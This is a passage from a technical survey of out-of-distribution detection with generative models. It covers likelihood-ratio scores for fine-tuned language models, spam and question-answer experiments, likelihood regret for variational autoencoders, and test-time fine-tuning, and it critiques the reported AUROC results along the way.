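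The likelihood threshold flags the familiar text first, because its log-likelihood of −600 is far below the unfamiliar text's −31. The ratio ranks the two correctly, because fine-tuning made the familiar text easier to predict and the unfamiliar text harder.

Zhang and colleagues found this reversal in Llama 2 models fine-tuned on 20 Newsgroups, a set of posts to online discussion groups. The AUROCs for the version with 7 billion parameters were:

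| Unfamiliar texts | Likelihood threshold | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Multi30K (image captions) | 0.002 | 1.000 |
| RTE (short texts for testing inference) | 0.063 | 1.000 |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 0.755 | 1.000 |

They attribute the reversal to length, because the newsgroup posts are much longer than the texts in SST-2 and RTE. The IMDB reviews are also long, but the likelihood is not reversed for them.

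An AUROC of 0.008 also means that flagging *high* likelihoods would have given 0.992. Length alone therefore probably separates these sets almost perfectly, so the ratio's score of 1.000 is weak evidence that it detects differences in subject matter. IMDB is a better test, but Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, also came close to a perfect score there without any fine-tuning. They measured distances between a pretrained model's internal representations of texts, and their AUROC was 0.990 on IMDB and 1.000 on the other three sets.

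Dividing log p_θ by the number of tokens is a simpler way to correct for length. This also corrects the ranking in the invented example, because −2.0 is higher than −3.1.

The ratio can still help when texts differ in how predictable they are per token. A familiar text full of technical terms might have an average log-likelihood per token of −4.0 after fine-tuning and −5.5 before, while a simple unfamiliar sentence has −2.9 after and −2.5 before. The fine-tuned model's average alone would wrongly rank the unfamiliar sentence as more in-distribution, but the ratio ranks the two correctly. Ouyang and colleagues provide evidence of this in practice. With IMDB as the ID set and Yelp business reviews as OOD, their ratio had an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.889 for *perplexity*, which depends only on the average log-likelihood per token.

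The ratio doesn't entirely remove the effect of length, because R is a sum over tokens. Suppose fine-tuning improves a 300-token unfamiliar text by 0.1 nats per token, perhaps because it shares some phrasing with the ID data, and improves a 10-token familiar text by 1.0 nats per token. Their scores are −30 and −10, so the unfamiliar text looks more familiar. Dividing R by the number of tokens gives −0.1 and −1.0, which ranks them correctly. If p_ref and p_θ were exactly p_out and p_in, the undivided sum would be optimal by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, since a longer text provides more evidence. Dividing by length can help only because the models approximate those distributions imperfectly.

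### From small recurrent models to Llama

Gangal, Arora and colleagues were the first to apply the ratio to natural language, in *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* (2019). They adapted the corrupted-data reference of Ren and colleagues to requests to a digital assistant. Both models were small LSTMs, and they trained the reference on requests in which each word had a 50% chance of being replaced at random. For the test, annotators wrote about 4,600 sensible requests outside the assistant's known categories, which form the ROSTD dataset.

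On ROSTD, only one of the three versions of the ratio had a higher AUROC than the likelihood, although Gangal and colleagues conclude that the ratio always improved on it. The likelihood of the simple language model had an AUROC of 0.954. The ratio had 0.947 when all replacement words were equally likely, 0.936 when a word's probability was proportional to its frequency, and 0.964 when it was proportional to the square root of its frequency. On SNIPS, another set of requests, all three versions beat the likelihood, and the best raised the AUROC from 0.817 to 0.940.

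In *Towards Textual Out-of-Domain Detection without In-Domain Labels*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2022) instead computed the ratio using GPT-2, an older and much smaller model than Llama 2, before and after fine-tuning. The ratio was a baseline for their own detector, which did better. Their detector relied on *contrastive learning*, which trains a network to place related texts close together and unrelated ones far apart.

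Ouyang and colleagues then made the ratio their main method. They left the smallest GPT-2 unchanged and trained a *prefix*, a set of vectors that the model processes before the text, to raise the likelihood of ID text. The prefix has about 10 million parameters, whereas fine-tuning the whole model would train 124 million. Removing the prefix restores the reference model.

Zhang and colleagues returned to the pair that Jin and colleagues had tried, with much larger models. They also reran the older methods on the same splits of the data. The last column is for a method that uses the class labels of the ID requests, which the others don't need:

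| Dataset | Llama-7B likelihood | Llama-7B ratio | Contrastive learning | Method with class labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 0.960 | 0.994 | 0.990 | 0.998 |
| SNIPS | 0.912 | 0.993 | 0.963 | 0.978 |
| CLINC150 | 0.821 | 0.917 | 0.902 | 0.982 |

The ratio did best among the methods without labels, reversing the result of Jin and colleagues, though its lead on ROSTD was small.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the change to the larger models, but they did not run GPT-2 in the same set-up, so they did not measure the effect of size directly. Llama-13B scored 0.915 on CLINC150, no better than Llama-7B, and Ouyang and colleagues had already scored 0.928 on that dataset with GPT-2. The two set-ups may differ, since the older LSTM ratio scored 0.902 in one paper and 0.883 in the other. Even so, the CLINC150 results give little reason to think that a larger model makes the ratio work.

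CLINC150 contains requests to a voice assistant in 150 categories, and its OOD inputs are requests that fit none of them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the method with labels benefits from having so many categories to learn from. On their version of SNIPS, which had only five ID categories, the ratio did better than that method.

The ratio may also be weak on CLINC150 because familiar and unfamiliar requests share a style. Fine-tuning teaches the model how people talk to a voice assistant, which makes both kinds of request easier to predict. The errors that Ouyang and colleagues examined fit this explanation, since the OOD requests their detector missed often began with the same two words as ID requests, such as "can you" or "what is". A left-to-right model scores these words without using the rest of the sentence, so they lower R whether or not the request is familiar. In a short request,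 these two words can make up a large part of the total.

On these requests, Ouyang and colleagues raised the AUROC from 0.928 to 0.943 by training a separate prefix for each category and using the one that gave the highest likelihood. They reached 0.954 by instead replacing the base model with a reference whose prefix they had trained on 250 OOD requests, and 0.967 by making both changes. Like tuning on an OOD validation set, the second change works only if the available OOD requests resemble later ones.

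### Spam

Spam filtering puts the assumption about human language under more strain. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-7B on legitimate messages only and treated spam as OOD. They then repeated the test with a reference model fine-tuned on spam. The AUROCs were:

| Dataset | Likelihood threshold | Ratio, base model as reference | Ratio, reference fine-tuned on spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingSpam (emails) | 0.552 | 0.967 | 0.998 |
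| Enron (emails) | 0.721 | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| SpamAssassin (emails) | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.998 |
| SMS (text messages) | 0.960 | 0.866 | 1.000 |

On the text messages, the plain likelihood did clearly better than the ratio with the base model. Zhang and colleagues explain that SMS spam isn't ordinary language, because it often contains deliberate misspellings meant to get past filters. Both the base model and the fine-tuned one assign low probability to such spellings, so much of their effect cancels in R. They give a similar explanation for SpamAssassin, whose messages include email headers and other structured data.

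The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, which they could have done by correcting the spelling and scoring the messages again. Message length could also contribute to the result. Advertisements may well be longer than notes between friends, and if the spam messages are longer than the legitimate ones, the plain likelihood would flag them for their length alone.

A larger base model did not help either. With Llama-13B, the ratio's AUROC fell to 0.810 on the text messages and also fell on LingSpam and SpamAssassin.

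Fine-tuning the reference on spam solved the problem, but this is an ordinary classification task when examples of both kinds are available. A support vector machine, a much older type of classifier that needs much less compute, scored 0.997 on the text messages. The ratio with the base model is most useful when nobody has collected examples of what the detector should catch.

### Scoring questions and answers

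A question to a chatbot may be too short to give much evidence of where it came from, so Zhang and colleagues also use the fine-tuned model's answer as evidence. MetaMath, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on mathematics problems, gives sensible solutions to those problems but strange replies to other questions. When the researchers asked it whether the US has nuclear power plants, it calculated the percentage of states that have them and gave 30 as its final answer.

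For a question q and a generated answer a, they define four scores. In logarithms these are:

- Question only: R_q = log p_ref(q) − log p_θ(q)
- Answer only: R_a = log p_ref(a) − log p_θ(a), with the answer scored as if no question came before it
- Question and answer together: R_{q,a} = log p_ref(q, a) − log p_θ(q, a)
- Answer given the question: R_{a|q} = R_{q,a} − R_q

They tested models for mathematics, law and medicine on questions from their own fields and on three sets of other questions. SQuAD 2.0 and BoolQ contain general factual questions, and PIQA is about everyday physical tasks. Including two sizes of MetaMath, this makes 18 comparisons. The table gives AUROCs for some of them, all with 7-billion-parameter models, followed by the average and the lowest value over all 18:

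| Familiar / unfamiliar questions | Question only | Answer only | Both together | Answer given question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH / SQuAD 2.0 | 0.214 | 0.638 | 0.653 | 0.739 |
| MATH / BoolQ | 0.130 | 0.614 | 0.636 | 0.751 |
| MATH / PIQA | 0.968 | 0.921 | 0.987 | 0.988 |
| Law / BoolQ | 0.387 | 0.888 | 0.269 | 0.131 |
| Medicine / BoolQ | 0.927 | 0.801 | 0.907 | 0.352 |
| Average of 18 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
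| Lowest of 18 | 0.052 | 0.496 | 0.205 | 0.005 |

Zhang and colleagues write that the answer-only score consistently outperforms the others and always has an AUROC above 0.5, but their full results contradict both claims. The answer-only score was best in only three of the 18 comparisons, all with the law model. In all 12 mathematics comparisons, the score for the answer given the question had a higher AUROC. With the larger MetaMath model, the answer-only score had an AUROC of 0.496 when separating GSM8K problems, which are school mathematics questions, from SQuAD 2.0.

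The answer-only score does have the highest average of the four scores, and it is the only one that never gets the order of the questions badly wrong. Someone who cannot test on unfamiliar questions in advance might reasonably prefer it for that reason.

The score for the answer given the question can go wrong because of where the answer comes from. If the fine-tuned model samples the answer from its own distribution, the average of R_{a|q} over possible answers to a question q is

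−KL(p_θ(a | q) ‖ p_ref(a | q))

This is negative or zero for every question. The score therefore measures how much fine-tuning has changed the model's answers to that question, and a larger change counts as a sign of familiarity. Fine-tuning on mathematics evidently changed the answers to mathematics problems most. Fine-tuning on law seems to have changed the answers to legal questions less than the answers to PIQA questions, since the AUROC for legal questions against PIQA was 0.005. Answer length may also matter, because the divergence adds up over tokens.

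The shortness of the questions doesn't fully explain why the question-only score fails. If the questions were simply uninformative, the AUROC should be near 0.5, but for mathematics against SQuAD 2.0 and BoolQ it was between 0.05 and 0.26, so the score separated the questions well but ranked them in the wrong order. This may be because developers often train chat models to predict only the answers in their training examples, which gives no particular reason to expect the likelihood of familiar questions to rise.

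An operator could use the score to reject unfamiliar questions or to send them to the general model instead of the specialist. With three of the four scores, the specialist has to write an answer before the operator can decide. Tint (2025), in *PROOD*, also judges a prompt together with the model's response, because a disguised harmful prompt can look harmless on its own.

### Evidence from newer models

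Zhang and colleagues used Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, both from 2023. More recent work has discussed the ratio more than tested it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes the ratio as one of several detectors for language models and cites experiments with the LLaMA family in which fine-tuning on in-distribution data improved detection.

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, object that comparing a base model with a fine-tuned one takes a prohibitive amount of compute and assumes that the base model covers every anomaly. The objection about compute seems too strong when a fine-tuned model is already in use, because the comparison then adds roughly one more pass over each text. The SMS results support the objection about coverage.

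Their own detector flags harmful prompts by comparing a prompt's representations in three pretrained networks with those of about 40,000 safe prompts. At a cutoff that caught 95% of the texts in OffensEval, a set of offensive social media posts, it wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe prompts, compared with 75.2% for the best competing method. The safe prompts came from collections of instructions for chatbots, so the detector may have told them apart from the posts partly by format instead of harm. Ganguly and colleagues did not compare their detector with the ratio, so their results don't show which works better.

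It is also unclear how the ratio would behave with a stronger base model. Such a model should represent unfamiliar text better, but it may also predict the ID text so well that fine-tuning has little left to improve. The same problem occurred with the general-image model on CIFAR-10.

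## Likelihood regret: refitting a variational autoencoder's encoder to one input

A ratio score usually compares two models trained before the test input arrives. *Likelihood regret*, which Xiao and colleagues proposed for VAEs, instead refits the VAE's encoder to the test input and measures how much the estimated log-likelihood rises. If the VAE was trained on CIFAR-10, the rise should be smaller for another CIFAR-10 photograph than for an image of a house number, because the encoder should already be close to its best setting for the photograph. The name comes from online learning, where regret measures how much better a learner could have done in hindsight.

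### Computing the score

For each input x, the encoder outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution q(z|x) over codes. Let q̂ be the Gaussian that gives x the highest possible ELBO while the decoder stays fixed. The regret is

Regret(x) = ELBO(x; q̂) − ELBO(x; q)

and a higher value means that x is more likely OOD. In theory it is never negative, because q̂ only has to suit one input, while training chose the encoder's weights to do well on average over the whole training set.

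The algorithm approximates this in five steps:

1. Estimate the log-likelihood of x with the trained VAE.
2. Copy the encoder and freeze the decoder.
3. Train the copy on x alone for a fixed number of steps, each of which tries to raise the ELBO of x.
4. Estimate the log-likelihood again, using the refitted encoder.
5. Subtract the first estimate from the second.

Refitting for the next input starts again from the original encoder. A second version of the score keeps the encoder's weights fixed and adjusts the mean and variance directly, starting from the encoder's values for x.

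For steps 1 and 4, Xiao and colleagues use a tighter bound than the ELBO. They draw K codes z₁, …, z_K from the encoder's distribution and compute

log [ (1/K) Σ_k p_θ(x|z_k) p(z_k) / q(z_k|x) ]

On average this equals the ELBO when K = 1, and it approaches log p_θ(x) as K grows.

### What refitting the encoder measures

A VAE's distribution over images depends only on the prior and the decoder. Refitting the encoder changes neither, so the refitted model p_γ is identical to p_θ. The true likelihood gain G is therefore zero for every input, and only the lower bound on the likelihood rises.

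The ELBO falls short of log p_θ(x) by the KL divergence from the encoder's distribution to p_θ(z|x), the true distribution of codes given x, or *true posterior*. Since log p_θ(x) is the same for q and q̂, the regret is the difference between their two shortfalls:

Regret(x) = KL(q(z|x)‖p_θ(z|x)) − KL(q̂(z|x)‖p_θ(z|x))

The regret is therefore at most the KL divergence from the encoder's distribution to the true posterior, and equals it only if a Gaussian can match the true posterior exactly. Regret measures how much worse the encoder does on x than the best Gaussian would.

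*Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (Cremer, Li and Duvenaud, 2018) calls this quantity the *amortization gap*. A single encoder spreads, or "amortizes", the work of finding codes across all inputs, but the code it produces for any particular input may be poor. According to *The Diffusion Encoder* (2026), this gap is often the largest part of the difference between the ELBO and the log-likelihood.

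Xiao and colleagues describe regret as the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, but it resembles the scores of Ren and colleagues and Serrà and colleagues only in form. The ratio score R compares the probabilities that two models assign to x. Regret compares two estimates of the probability that a single model assigns to x, so the Neyman–Pearson lemma gives no reason to expect it to rank inputs well.

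An invented example with one-dimensional inputs shows how regret can correct a reversal. Suppose the training data cluster around 2 and −2. The VAE has the prior N(0, 1) and a decoder that adds noise of variance 1 to the code, so p_θ is N(0, 2) and gives its highest density to 0, where there are no training data. The true posterior is N(x/2, ½). The encoder has learned the right variance, but its mean is accurate only near the training data:

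| Input | Encoder's mean | Best mean | ELBO before | ELBO after | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (familiar) | 0.9 | 1 | −2.28 | −2.27 | 0.01 |
| 0 (unfamiliar) | 0.8 | 0 | −1.91 | −1.27 | 0.64 |

The ELBO is higher for the unfamiliar input both before and after refitting, so ranking by either value would put the two inputs in the wrong order. The regret ranks them correctly because log p_θ(x) cancels, leaving only the encoder's error. Because of this cancellation, a house number also gets no direct advantage from being a simple image.

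But an encoder will not necessarily do worse on unfamiliar inputs. If the encoder in this example had learned the straight line x/2, it would be exact everywhere, and the regret would be zero even for x = 1,000, which the plain threshold would flag. Regret works only if the encoder fails to generalize beyond the training distribution. The encoder must still generalize well within that distribution, because test inputs from it are also new to the encoder.

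A more accurate likelihood estimate could make detection worse. As the number of codes K grows, the estimates before and after refitting both approach log p_θ(x), so the score shrinks to zero for every input. A badly placed q can need an enormous number of codes for its estimate to get close to that limit, so the score does not vanish at practical values of K.

### Results

Xiao and colleagues trained one VAE on CIFAR-10 and another on FashionMNIST, using a decoder that gives each pixel value a probability for all 256 levels. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, the AUROCs were:

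| Unfamiliar images | Likelihood threshold | Regret, encoder refitted | Regret, mean and variance refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.193 | 0.875 | 0.843 |
| CelebA | 0.465 | 0.714 | 0.690 |
| LSUN | 0.494 | 0.691 | 0.640 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 0.998 | 0.976 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.074 | 0.991 | 0.963 |
| Single colour | 0.258 | 0.974 | 0.924 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.922 |

With the encoder refitted, regret never ranks a set in the wrong order, whereas each of the ratio scores did on at least one set in the same tests. Regret is weakest on CelebA and LSUN, which contain photographs, as CIFAR-10 does. A plausible explanation is that an encoder trained on varied photographs also finds good codes for faces and rooms, so its error on them is small. Even at 0.875 on SVHN, regret puts one pair in eight in the wrong order.

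The VAE trained on FashionMNIST gave much better results. Refitting its encoder gave an AUROC of at least 0.988 on all seven unfamiliar datasets, including MNIST, where the likelihood scored 0.201.

The paper's ROC plots give slightly different numbers from its table. On SVHN, the plots give 0.876 for regret and 0.161 for likelihood. On MNIST with the FashionMNIST model, they give 0.999 and 0.165, where the table has 0.988 and 0.201. Separate runs or samples might account for the differences, which don't affect the conclusion but are a reason not to read much into the second or third decimal place.

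Refitting the encoder's weights detects better than refitting the mean and variance directly on every set in the table. This is surprising because, for a single input, the weights affect the ELBO only through the mean and variance, so adjusting those two directly can reach an ELBO at least as high and should measure the encoder's error more accurately. When a reviewer asked why, Xiao and colleagues replied that optimizing the encoder is more constrained for familiar inputs and keeps their codes from moving too far. If so, an incomplete refit gives a better detection score than the exact amortization gap.

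### Why the decoder has to stay fixed

In an ablation, Xiao and colleagues refitted the encoder and decoder together. The AUROC on SVHN fell from 0.875 to 0.195, nearly the same as the 0.193 from thresholding the likelihood alone.

A decoder that has to fit only one image can do so whatever the image shows. It can ignore the code and learn to give each pixel's actual value a probability close to 1. The code then carries no information, so the encoder can match the prior at no cost, and the ELBO approaches its maximum of zero. If refitting took every input that far, the score would be

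0 − ELBO(x) = −ELBO(x)

which is the plain threshold's score. A few training steps would not reach this limit, but the nearly equal AUROCs suggest that the score had lost most of what distinguishes it from the likelihood.

When the decoder is frozen, an image can get a high ELBO only if the decoder can already produce it from some code. The code has just 100 numbers, and Xiao and colleagues describe this bottleneck as a natural form of regularization. Refitting the encoder can find a better code for an image of a house number, but it doesn't change which images the decoder can produce.

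Flows and autoregressive models have no separate encoder, so refitting any of their weights changes p_θ itself. The score is then a true likelihood gain, and overfitting to the single input becomes the main danger. In their reply to the reviewers, Xiao and colleagues limited it by refitting only the last block of a Glow and the last layer of a PixelCNN. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, the AUROCs were:

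| Unfamiliar images | PixelCNN, last layer refitted | Glow, last block refitted |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.889 | 0.894 |
| CelebA | 0.774 | 0.735 |
| LSUN | 0.686 | 0.643 |
| Single colour | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| Random noise | 0.975 | 1.000 |

These results are close to those for the VAE, so the idea does not depend on the amortization gap alone. They are also compatible with other safeguards, such as fine-tuning all the weights on altered copies of the input.

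### Encoder capacity, β and running time

If regret measures the encoder's error, it should depend on the encoder's design. Cremer and colleagues measured the amortization gap on training images by optimizing a separate Gaussian for each image. The average gap was 1.34 nats for MNIST, 4.22 for FashionMNIST and 37.47 for a simplified version of CIFAR-10. A larger encoder reduced the gap to 1.11 on MNIST and 3.09 on FashionMNIST.

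An unfamiliar input's regret has to exceed these gaps to stand out. The gap is much larger for CIFAR-10, which may help explain why regret separates unfamiliar images less well there than on FashionMNIST. However, Cremer and colleagues used different VAEs and did not test unfamiliar images.

A larger encoder does not necessarily make a better detector. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that too little capacity widens the gap on the training data, while an overly expressive encoder generalizes badly. Poor generalization would raise the regret of familiar test images. More capacity might also make the encoder accurate on some unfamiliar images, which would lower their regret. *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* (2026) separates the error caused by an encoder's limited capacity from that caused by incomplete training. Regret includes both errors, and neither is specific to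 unfamiliar inputs.

In practice, Xiao and colleagues found that detection differed little across several network structures, with and without fully connected layers. They also found that β-VAEs, which multiply the KL term of the ELBO by a factor β during training, behave much like ordinary VAEs. A β above 1 pushes the codes harder towards the prior and usually makes reconstruction worse.

Xiao and colleagues score an image in less than 0.3 seconds. This is much slower than one pass through a VAE because every input needs its own series of training steps, but the method requires no second model and no change to how the VAE is trained.

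### The reviewers' objections

The main objection in the published NeurIPS reviews of the paper by Xiao and colleagues was that it tested the ratio scores only on VAEs, although the scores were designed for flows and autoregressive models. One reviewer pointed out that someone free to choose any generative model could not tell from the results which combination of model and score works best. Another asked why anyone would use a VAE for detection when classifiers appeared to do better.

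Xiao and colleagues answered that they wanted a VAE already in use for another purpose to be able to detect inputs unlike its training data. Many systems train on unlabelled data, so a classifier may not be available. This is a reasonable case for the method, but it is narrower than a case for recommending VAEs as detectors.

The reviewers also asked for results on CIFAR-100, which the paper had left out. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, regret had an AUROC of only 0.582, compared with 0.489 for likelihood, 0.564 for the corrupted-data reference and 0.535 for the compression score, all on a VAE. One reviewer called this result a bit disappointing and noted that classifier-based methods reach around 0.9. Regret did much better with MNIST as the ID set and EMNIST, which includes handwritten letters, as the OOD set. Its AUROC there was 0.963, compared with 0.781 for likelihood.

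When asked whether regret works outside images, the authors tested it on the bacterial DNA dataset from Ren and colleagues. Regret raised a VAE's AUROC from 0.538 to 0.745, about the same as the ratio score had reached on that data.

Two reviewers raised their scores from 6 to 7 after the reply. One still found the new Glow and PixelCNN experiments rushed, because they refitted only the last layer and did not try alternatives such as optimizing the latent code directly.

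The meta-review of the paper by Xiao and colleagues adds that they did not analyse why the method might work or when it might not. Recognizing that the score measures the amortization gap answers the first part of this objection. Predicting when the score will fail would require knowing how an encoder behaves on inputs it was never trained on, which is nearly as hard as the original problem.

### Later comparisons

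Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Resultant*, tested regret with a different VAE, which had a code of 200 numbers and another kind of decoder. They averaged the results over five runs and also swapped the roles of the datasets:

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Likelihood threshold | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.249 | 0.855 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.235 | 0.967 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.278 | 0.705 |
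| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.077 | 0.349 |
| CIFAR-100 | CelebA | 0.582 | 0.528 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.999 | 0.948 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.999 | 0.931 |

The first two rows roughly reproduce the original results. The fourth shows a clear failure that the original tests did not reveal. When CIFAR-100 replaces CIFAR-10, regret ranks SVHN in the wrong order. In the last two rows, regret is less accurate than the plain threshold.

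Li, Wang and colleagues explain such losses by comparing average scores. The regret's average for OOD inputs minus its average for ID inputs is

{E_in[ELBO(x; q)] − E_out[ELBO(x; q)]} + {E_out[ELBO(x; q̂)] − E_in[ELBO(x; q̂)]}

The first bracket is the corresponding gap for the plain threshold, so regret widens the gap only if unfamiliar inputs have the higher ELBO after refitting. They probably will if the model gave them the higher likelihood to begin with. When the likelihood already ranks the two groups correctly, unfamiliar inputs usually still have the lower ELBO after refitting, which makes the second bracket negative.

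This follows because log p_θ(x) cancels, which removes useful information along with the misleading part. The AUROC won't necessarily fall, because a smaller gap can still separate the groups well if the scores are also less spread out. A wider gap also doesn't ensure a correct ranking, as the result for CIFAR-100 against SVHN shows.

Refitting may not be necessary to get this information from a VAE. Xiao and colleagues released their code and trained models. Huang, He and Lui (2024), in *Rethinking Test-time Likelihood*, built on the same small VAE, with a modified training objective. For each image, they record the reconstruction error, the length of the encoder's mean vector and the length of its vector of standard deviations. They then fit a simple statistical model to these numbers on the training set and flag images with unusual values.

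With CIFAR-10 as the ID set and SVHN as the OOD set, Huang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.99 for their method and list 0.88 for regret. With the roles reversed, the figures are 0.99 and 0.92. They argue that reconstruction and latent codes carry complementary evidence, which can cancel when a likelihood combines them into one number. Their method also modifies the training objective, so the comparison does not isolate the choice of score. On CIFAR-100 their method reached only 0.62, so similar photographs remained difficult for it too.

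## Fine-tuning a whole model on the test input

Refitting a VAE's encoder does not change the model's distribution over images. Chen and colleagues instead fine-tune all of a model's weights, so p_γ differs from p_θ and the score is a true likelihood gain. They apply this to VAEs, PixelCNN and RealNVP, a normalizing flow that predates Glow. In a footnote to their preprint, they say that they developed the idea independently of Xiao and colleagues, and they call the paper incremental to likelihood regret, which had already been published. The main additions are the theorems, the new algorithms and a much larger set of tests.

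### An ideal score that needs OOD data

Chen and colleagues started from the compression score, which uses a file compressor as a universal reference model. They found it unstable. When the ID set was Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets, correcting for compressed size could make detection worse than using the likelihood alone. They therefore looked for a reference model suited to the particular OOD data.

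They found one by accident. Because they tested most pairs of datasets in both directions, they often had a model trained on the OOD set as well as one trained on the ID set. Call the model trained on OOD data p_ω. For about 99.8% of the data in their experiments, the model trained on an image's own dataset gave it the higher likelihood. A CIFAR-10 model gives house numbers a misleadingly high likelihood, but a model trained on house numbers gives them a higher one still. This suggests the score

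log p_ω(x) − log p_θ(x)

which is the KL-based indicator discussed earlier, with its sign changed so that a high value means OOD. The practical methods try to approximate it without OOD training data.

### Fine-tuning on the unlabelled test set

The first practical approximation, *Naive Fine-tune*, replaces the OOD training set with the test set, which contains both ID and OOD images without labels. It copies p_θ and trains the copy on the whole test set to get p_γ. By the mixture argument, an exact model of this mixed data would rank inputs just as well as an exact model of the OOD data alone.

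The copy can also start from random weights, but it then needs many more passes through the data to detect out-of-distribution inputs well. Starting from p_θ gives good results after a few passes, which later suggested that a very short fine-tuning run might be enough.

Chen and colleagues describe the rule as a test of whether fine-tuning raises or lowers an input's likelihood, but zero is an unreliable cutoff. Suppose half of the test inputs are OOD and p_γ learns the mixture exactly. A photograph that could never come from p_out then has half its former probability, because p_γ splits its probability between the two kinds of image. Its log-likelihood falls by log 2, or 0.69 nats, which is tiny when an image's log-likelihood runs to thousands of nats. Fine-tuning also trains on that photograph, which could easily raise its log-likelihood by more than 0.69 nats. The scores can still rank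 inputs well if the OOD house numbers gain far more.

The method also requires the test set in advance. Chen and colleagues therefore tried three restricted versions. In the *online* version, the model scores each input after training only on the inputs that have arrived so far. Another version trains on 20% of the test data, to check that the method also works on inputs it has not trained on. The last divides the test set into blocks and handles each block separately. The average AUROCs were:

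| Data used for fine-tuning | VAE | PixelCNN | RealNVP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole test set | 0.987 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| Inputs so far (online) | 0.972 | 0.918 | 0.909 |
| 20% of the test set | 0.965 | 0.915 | 0.882 |
| Separate blocks | 0.976 | 0.888 | 0.904 |

The VAE loses at most about 0.02, while PixelCNN and RealNVP lose between 0.06 and 0.10. Chen and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is more specific to its data with the latter two models. A VAE passes every image through a small code, which may make it harder for the model to memorize individual images.

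OOD inputs remain common under all of these restrictions because the test sets pool the test images of two datasets. This gives p_γ many OOD examples to learn from. Results are likely to be worse on a stream with one OOD input in a thousand, for the same reason that a reference trained on a mixture is hard to use when w is small.

### Fine-tuning on a single input

*Single-shot Fine-tune* needs only the input it is scoring. It works as follows:

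1. Compute log p_θ(x) with the trained model.
2. Copy all of the model's weights to p_γ.
3. Make a batch of altered copies of x by shifting and rotating it at random.
4. Take one training step that raises the likelihood of the batch under p_γ.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until p_γ has taken 64 training steps.
6. Compute log p_γ(x) and combine the likelihood gain with a penalty.

Making altered copies is called *data augmentation*. It gives the model more than one image to learn from. The final score, again with the sign changed, is

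G(x) + (β/σ) |log p_θ(x) − μ|

where β is 0.1 and μ is the average log-likelihood of the ID training set. The algorithm defines σ as the variance of those log-likelihoods, although the symbol usually means the standard deviation. The penalty raises the score of any input whose likelihood is unusually high or unusually low, as a typicality test does. Naive Fine-tune adds the same penalty.

As with likelihood regret, a new CIFAR-10 photograph should gain only a little and a house number much more. But because p_γ is trained on x itself, nearly every input should gain something. The cutoff has to be above zero, and we would have to set it using the scores of held-out ID inputs.

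Chen and colleagues argue that training a model at test time is fair because a generative model's training objective needs no labels and the method uses no input other than x, which any detector must see.

Speed is a more serious problem. Scoring one input takes about 7 seconds, compared with 0.36 seconds for the likelihood alone. For the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, that is more than 19 hours instead of one. Naive Fine-tune takes about 60,000 training steps in total, as many as Single-shot Fine-tune takes for 940 inputs. If a step takes the same time in both methods, Naive Fine-tune is faster for larger batches of inputs checked at once.

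### The penalty depends on the units

The weight β = 0.1 does not have a fixed meaning, because changing the units of the log-likelihood changes the gain and the penalty in different ways. Suppose the log-likelihoods of the training images have a standard deviation of 1,000 nats. A house number lies 3,000 nats above their mean and gains 100 nats from fine-tuning. With σ as the variance, the penalty is 0.1 × 3,000 / 1,000², or 0.0003. The table repeats the calculation in other units, and with σ as the standard deviation:

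| Units of log-likelihood | Gain | Penalty, σ as variance | Penalty, σ as standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nats per image | 100 | 0.0003 | 0.3 |
| Bits per image | 144 | 0.0002 | 0.3 |
| Nats per dimension | 0.033 | 0.92 | 0.3 |

In nats per image, the penalty has almost no effect, whether σ is the variance or the standard deviation. In nats per dimension, the penalty is 28 times the gain if σ is the variance and 9 times if σ is the standard deviation. The score would then mostly measure how far an input's likelihood is from the average, and fine-tuning would contribute little.

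Anyone who reimplements the method therefore has to use the original units as well as the original β. Dividing the gain by the standard deviation too would be safer, because it would make the whole score independent of units, but β would then have to be chosen again.

### Results on 92 pairs of datasets

Most earlier papers on generative detectors tested between one and ten pairs of datasets. Chen and colleagues tested 92 pairs, drawn from 14 sets. Some of these sets, such as SVHN and CelebA, had been used in earlier tests. Others included KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters), TinyImagenet (a reduced version of ImageNet), random noise and single-colour images. Fourteen sets can form 182 pairs if the order matters, so the benchmark covers about half of them.

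They count 28 of the 92 pairs as failures of the plain likelihood. Its performance varies widely even for a single ID set. With CelebA as the ID set, its AUROC was 0.98 for LSUN scenes and 0.02 for SVHN.

Detectors built on classifiers were also inconsistent across datasets. One that measures distances between a classifier's internal features had an AUROC of 0.982 with SVHN as the ID set and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, but 0.382 for Omniglot against FashionMNIST.

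The table gives average AUROCs over the benchmark. The two-sided test flags an input if its likelihood ranks unusually high or low among those of the training images.

| Score | VAE | PixelCNN | RealNVP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood threshold | 0.701 | 0.723 | 0.692 |
| Ratio with corrupted-data reference | 0.695 | 0.775 | 0.640 |
| Two-sided likelihood test | 0.897 | 0.843 | 0.897 |
| Single-shot Fine-tune | 0.958 | 0.976 | 0.943 |
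| Naive Fine-tune | 0.987 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| Ideal score, trained on OOD data | 0.991 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

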